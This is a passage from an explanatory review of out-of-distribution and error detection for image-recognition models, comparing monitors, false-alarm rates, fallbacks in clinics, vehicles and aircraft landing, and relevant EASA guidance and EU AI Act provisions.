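D(f) = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

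where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. An ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope depends on the model, so retraining a network changes which images deserve an alarm.

They also argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, the second step lowered a network's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still right. Calling those images out-of-distribution is a matter of choice, but it is usually much clearer whether an answer is wrong, provided somebody has labelled the image.

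To find out how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide, the researchers paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine sets of unusual images. Three of the nine showed unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that flagged every unusual image and no ordinary one.

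In the unknown-class scenarios, this detector removed a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It removed a smaller share in the scenarios with altered or attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The detector missed only errors on ordinary images, so its score depends on how common those images are. Suppose a model gets 5% of ordinary images wrong. In a test with 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 of unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector removes the 10,000 errors on unknown classes but not the 500 on ordinary images, or 95% of the total. If only 100 out of 10,000 images show unknown classes, it removes 100 of 595 errors, or 17%. A system that rarely receives images of unknown classes would therefore benefit much less than the experiment suggests.

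Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the results depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching errors or OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box rejects an image if its internal features fall outside the ranges that the training images produced. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at catching OOD images. A developer who relied on the usual OOD test could therefore overlook the monitor that catches the most errors.

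The choice of target also affects how developers should build a monitor. Most monitors learn what is normal from all the training images, including the few that the network misclassifies. Without those few, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. This small gain takes almost no extra effort.

### Why the right alarm depends on the model

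In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose that a detector should flag the images its model misclassifies and accept the rest. They offer this as a way to settle how a detector should treat familiar objects under covariate shift, since some benchmarks reward flagging such images and others penalise it. If the model classifies only some of them correctly, it is wrong either to flag them all or to accept them all.

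To show that neither is realistic, they tested a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of the same network on four collections of shifted images. They scored each image by the model's confidence and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Collection | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
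| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

On ImageNet-R, CLIP is right on 61% of images and ResNet-50 is wrong on 64%, so rejecting every image would discard many correct answers from CLIP, while accepting every image would let through many wrong ones from ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A, the threshold accepted more than four in five images even though all of ResNet-50's answers were wrong. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its photographs were chosen to make a ResNet-50 fail.

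Averly and Chao also suggest a better way to set the threshold. Developers usually choose one that accepts 95% of all ordinary images, including those the model gets wrong. Accepting 95% of only the ordinary images it gets right allows a stricter threshold, because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. With this change, all five detectors the researchers tested rejected more images of unknown classes. Plain confidence improved the most and was also generally the best score for separating right answers from wrong ones on both ordinary and shifted images.

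### Noticing that a camera has changed

An alarm about individual errors may not reveal their common cause. If a clinic replaces its camera, a monitor might flag a few more images, and a doctor would check each one. But the clinic also needs to know that every image has changed, because the accuracy it measured with the old camera may no longer apply. A technician can confirm the change by checking equipment records or comparing images, whereas confirming an error requires a diagnosis.

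A lasting shift is also much easier to detect than a single shifted image. Under the assumptions used earlier for normally distributed scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only about 18% of shifted images when it flags 5% of ordinary ones. But over 200 images, it would raise about 10 alarms with the old camera and 36 with the new one. If the images are independent, the number of alarms with the old camera has a standard deviation of about 3, so the increase would be unmistakable. Images from the same day often share lighting, so a real clinic would need to allow for more variation in the number of alarms.

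Guérin and colleagues accept that it can be useful to call a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. They suggest that developers could use this definition to detect a drop in performance over time, though they treat this as a separate problem from judging individual images. A clinic has reason to solve both problems. It could respond to an alarm about a batch by labeling a sample and measuring the model's accuracy again, and to an alarm about one image by sending that image to a doctor.

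### Better models or better monitors?

Instead of building a detector, a developer could spend the same effort on making the model generalise. Li and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that many users want a model that copes with harmless changes. A better model also makes fewer errors without raising any false alarms.

Averly and Chao argue that the two aims support each other, because models that were more accurate on shifted images also scored higher at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Their evidence for shifted images is weaker than it looks. They used the F1 score,

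F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of accepted answers that are right and R is the share of right answers that the detector accepts. A detector that accepted everything would have R = 1 and P equal to the model's accuracy. Its F1 score would be 0.53 for a model with 36.2% accuracy and 0.93 for one with 87.7%, although it detects nothing in either case. The score therefore rises with accuracy even if detection does not improve.

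The evidence for ordinary images is better because it uses a measure that does not depend on how many answers are wrong. The researchers measured the share of wrong answers that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of right ones. More accurate models generally did better, but a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe did worse than its accuracy would suggest. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar problem with modern training recipes.

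The main reply to the objection is that developers can measure generalisation only on shifts they have collected or imitated. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. A developer cannot know from American test data how well the model will generalise there. Better generalisation also does not help a classifier name a fox if its only labels are "cat" and "dog".

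Like the model, a monitor cannot be tested on every future shift. It is most useful when its weaknesses differ from the model's. For example, a brightness or sharpness check may still work when an unfamiliar image has made the model's confidence unreliable.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model receives 10,000 images and would misread 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the misread images and falsely flags 5% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

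| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Read correctly | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are justified. The monitor is still useful, because the error rate among the accepted images falls from 1% to about 0.1%. In general, if the model misreads a share π of the images, and the monitor catches a share r of those and falsely flags a share f of the others, then

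share of justified alarms = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half of the alarms to be justified in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Improving the model lowers the share of alarms that are justified. If it misread only 50 images, the same monitor would raise about 543 alarms, and 45 of them (8%) would be justified. If a shift increased the misread images to 1,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be justified, but the monitor would miss 100 errors instead of 10. This assumes that the monitor works equally well after the shift, but the tests of confidence in fog and low light give reason to doubt that.

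Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Let H be the harm from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of the fallback, and p the probability that the answer is wrong. If the fallback always prevents the harm, the system should use it when

p · H > c, or p > c/H.

In the example, the system uses the fallback 585 times to prevent 90 errors. Ignoring the expense of the monitor itself, the monitor is therefore worth having if one wrong answer does more harm than 6.5 fallbacks. One threshold cannot suit every system, because some fallbacks do more harm than others. It can be sensible to flag a foggy image that the model will probably read correctly if the fallback does little harm, but a system with a dangerous fallback needs much stronger evidence of an error.

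### Fallbacks in a clinic and in a moving vehicle

At these rates, a clinic that photographs 200 eyes a day would have about 12 alarms a day, about two of them justified, and would miss an error about once every five days. If a specialist reviews the flagged images remotely, 12 reviews a day may be a modest workload compared with reading all 200. If every alarm means a trip to another hospital, about ten patients a day would travel unnecessarily. The Thai clinics had a similar problem, and Google's team eased it by changing what happened after a rejection.

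The easiest fallback in a clinic is often to retake the picture. This works best if something changes between attempts, such as the lighting or the camera settings. In the ImageNet-ES experiments, the best manual settings recovered most of the accuracy that networks lost with automatic exposure. Retaking the picture doesn't help if the problem is in the patient's eye, or if the model has never learned the disease.

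A vehicle has much less time. At ten images a second, a camera takes 10,000 images in about 17 minutes, and 585 alarms would average one every 1.7 seconds. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Developers could require three alarms in a row before the car responds. If the alarms were independent, this would reduce the false positive rate from 5% to 0.0125%, but it would also lower the share of errors caught from 90% to 73%. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so false alarms would often repeat and the false positive rate would fall by less. Waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres.

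A vehicle also has several fallbacks between carrying on and stopping:

- It can slow down and leave a larger gap, which suits fog because the danger usually lasts for a while and the images may still be partly usable.
- It can rely more on another sensor, such as radar, if the vehicle has one and the same conditions do not impair it.
- It can hand control to a driver who is alert and has enough time to respond. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns warnings that may have come too late.
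- It can stop, although stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane creates a new hazard.

An aircraft on approach cannot stop, but its pilots can break off the landing and climb away. An alarm from the monitor just before touchdown leaves them much less room to do this than one several kilometres out.

Hodge and colleagues add a slower response, updating the training data and the model with the flagged images. Better detection does not make a system safer if nothing responds to the alarm. Hodge and colleagues also stress that a detector affects the design of the whole system, because its alarms have to reach a person or a fallback in time.

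### Detection as part of a safety case

Engineers justify the use of a dangerous machine by making a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. That environment is called the operational design domain (ODD), and it might include limits on rain, speed or time of day. The argument may not hold outside the ODD, so the system should be able to recognise when it has left.

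Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers derive the requirements for a detector from the hazards of the whole system and state them as numbers that can be tested, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. They also recommend monitoring throughout the system's life and recording any evidence that its safety requirements are no longer met.

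Developers can use OOD detection before deployment to look for gaps and mistakes in the training data. The review cites a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which wrong training labels clearly reduced overall detection performance. Many of the algorithms could not separate misclassified ordinary images from OOD ones.

### Three monitors for an aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several kinds of monitor on a single task, runway detection in images taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on synthetic images and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box in the wrong place or added a false one.

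Each monitor looked for a different problem:

- The **ODD monitor** checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach.
- The **shift monitor** measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.
- The **error monitor** was a version of Outside-the-Box. It compared the network's internal values for each predicted box with the values behind correct predictions in training.

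The table gives results for 2,212 test images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors removed | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Shift | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

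Without a monitor, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The three monitors together removed about half of these errors, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that each caught errors the others missed. But if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its alarms would be justified. Only the error monitor clearly exceeded this rate. The ODD and shift monitors barely did, so they did little to separate errors from correct results on these images.

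The results were very different with simulated corruptions. The table shows results at the strongest of three severities, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Shift monitor: errors removed | Shift monitor: correct results rejected | Error monitor: errors removed | Error monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
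| Frosted glass blur | 40.7% | 28.4% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The shift monitor removed every error under strong brightness, defocus blur and noise because it rejected every image. In the strongest fog it rejected about 95% of the images, although the runway detector handled 71% of them correctly. It detected the unusual conditions well but could not identify which results were wrong.

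The error monitor missed most of the errors, and under strong noise it did worse than random rejection. Only 36% of its alarms were justified, although 82% of the images contained errors. One likely reason is that it checks the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network fails to find a runway.

These results support using both kinds of monitor. Dario and colleagues recommend rejecting clearly shifted images first and then looking for errors among the rest. They accept the many false alarms on corrupted images because such images are rare, but fog can last for an entire approach, and the fallback would then have to work for the whole landing. They conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. The shift monitor was deliberately simple, so a better one might reject fewer. The study also evaluated each image separately, whereas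 a real system could combine evidence from many images of the same approach.

### Guidance, standards and law

European aviation rules do not yet set detailed requirements for such monitors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes its current guidance and proposals in a paper for a September 2026 conference. It published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 for a ten-week consultation.

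EASA expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and performance monitoring. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage falling performance and data drift after deployment. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over. EASA thus addresses both the alarm and the fallback but leaves the choice of detector to the applicant.

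Defining the operational domain is itself difficult. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about a system's use into requirements for its machine-learning parts. The researchers in the landing study had a similar problem. Only 64% of the images in their public training set met their own limits for a normal approach, and they had to remove the rest.

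The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in glare. Developers following the standard are expected to look for unknown hazardous situations as well as reduce the risk from known ones, which is close to the reasoning behind out-of-distribution detection.

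The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies more widely. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans for this. The article does not mention OOD detection, so a developer could use a monitor and a fallback as part of the evidence for robustness, or try to meet the requirement in other ways.

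The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing Article 15, but it affects when and where the article applies. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

| System | Date from which high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics and employment | 2 December 2027 |
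| AI in products under Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An eye-screening model that counts as a high-risk medical device would fall under the second date. Its duties could also be narrower than those set out in Article 15, because the amendment allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

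Aircraft and road vehicles come under Section B of the same annex, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation law. EASA responded to those requirements with its 2025 proposal, so the duties for a vision-based landing system will depend on the aviation rules that follow from it.
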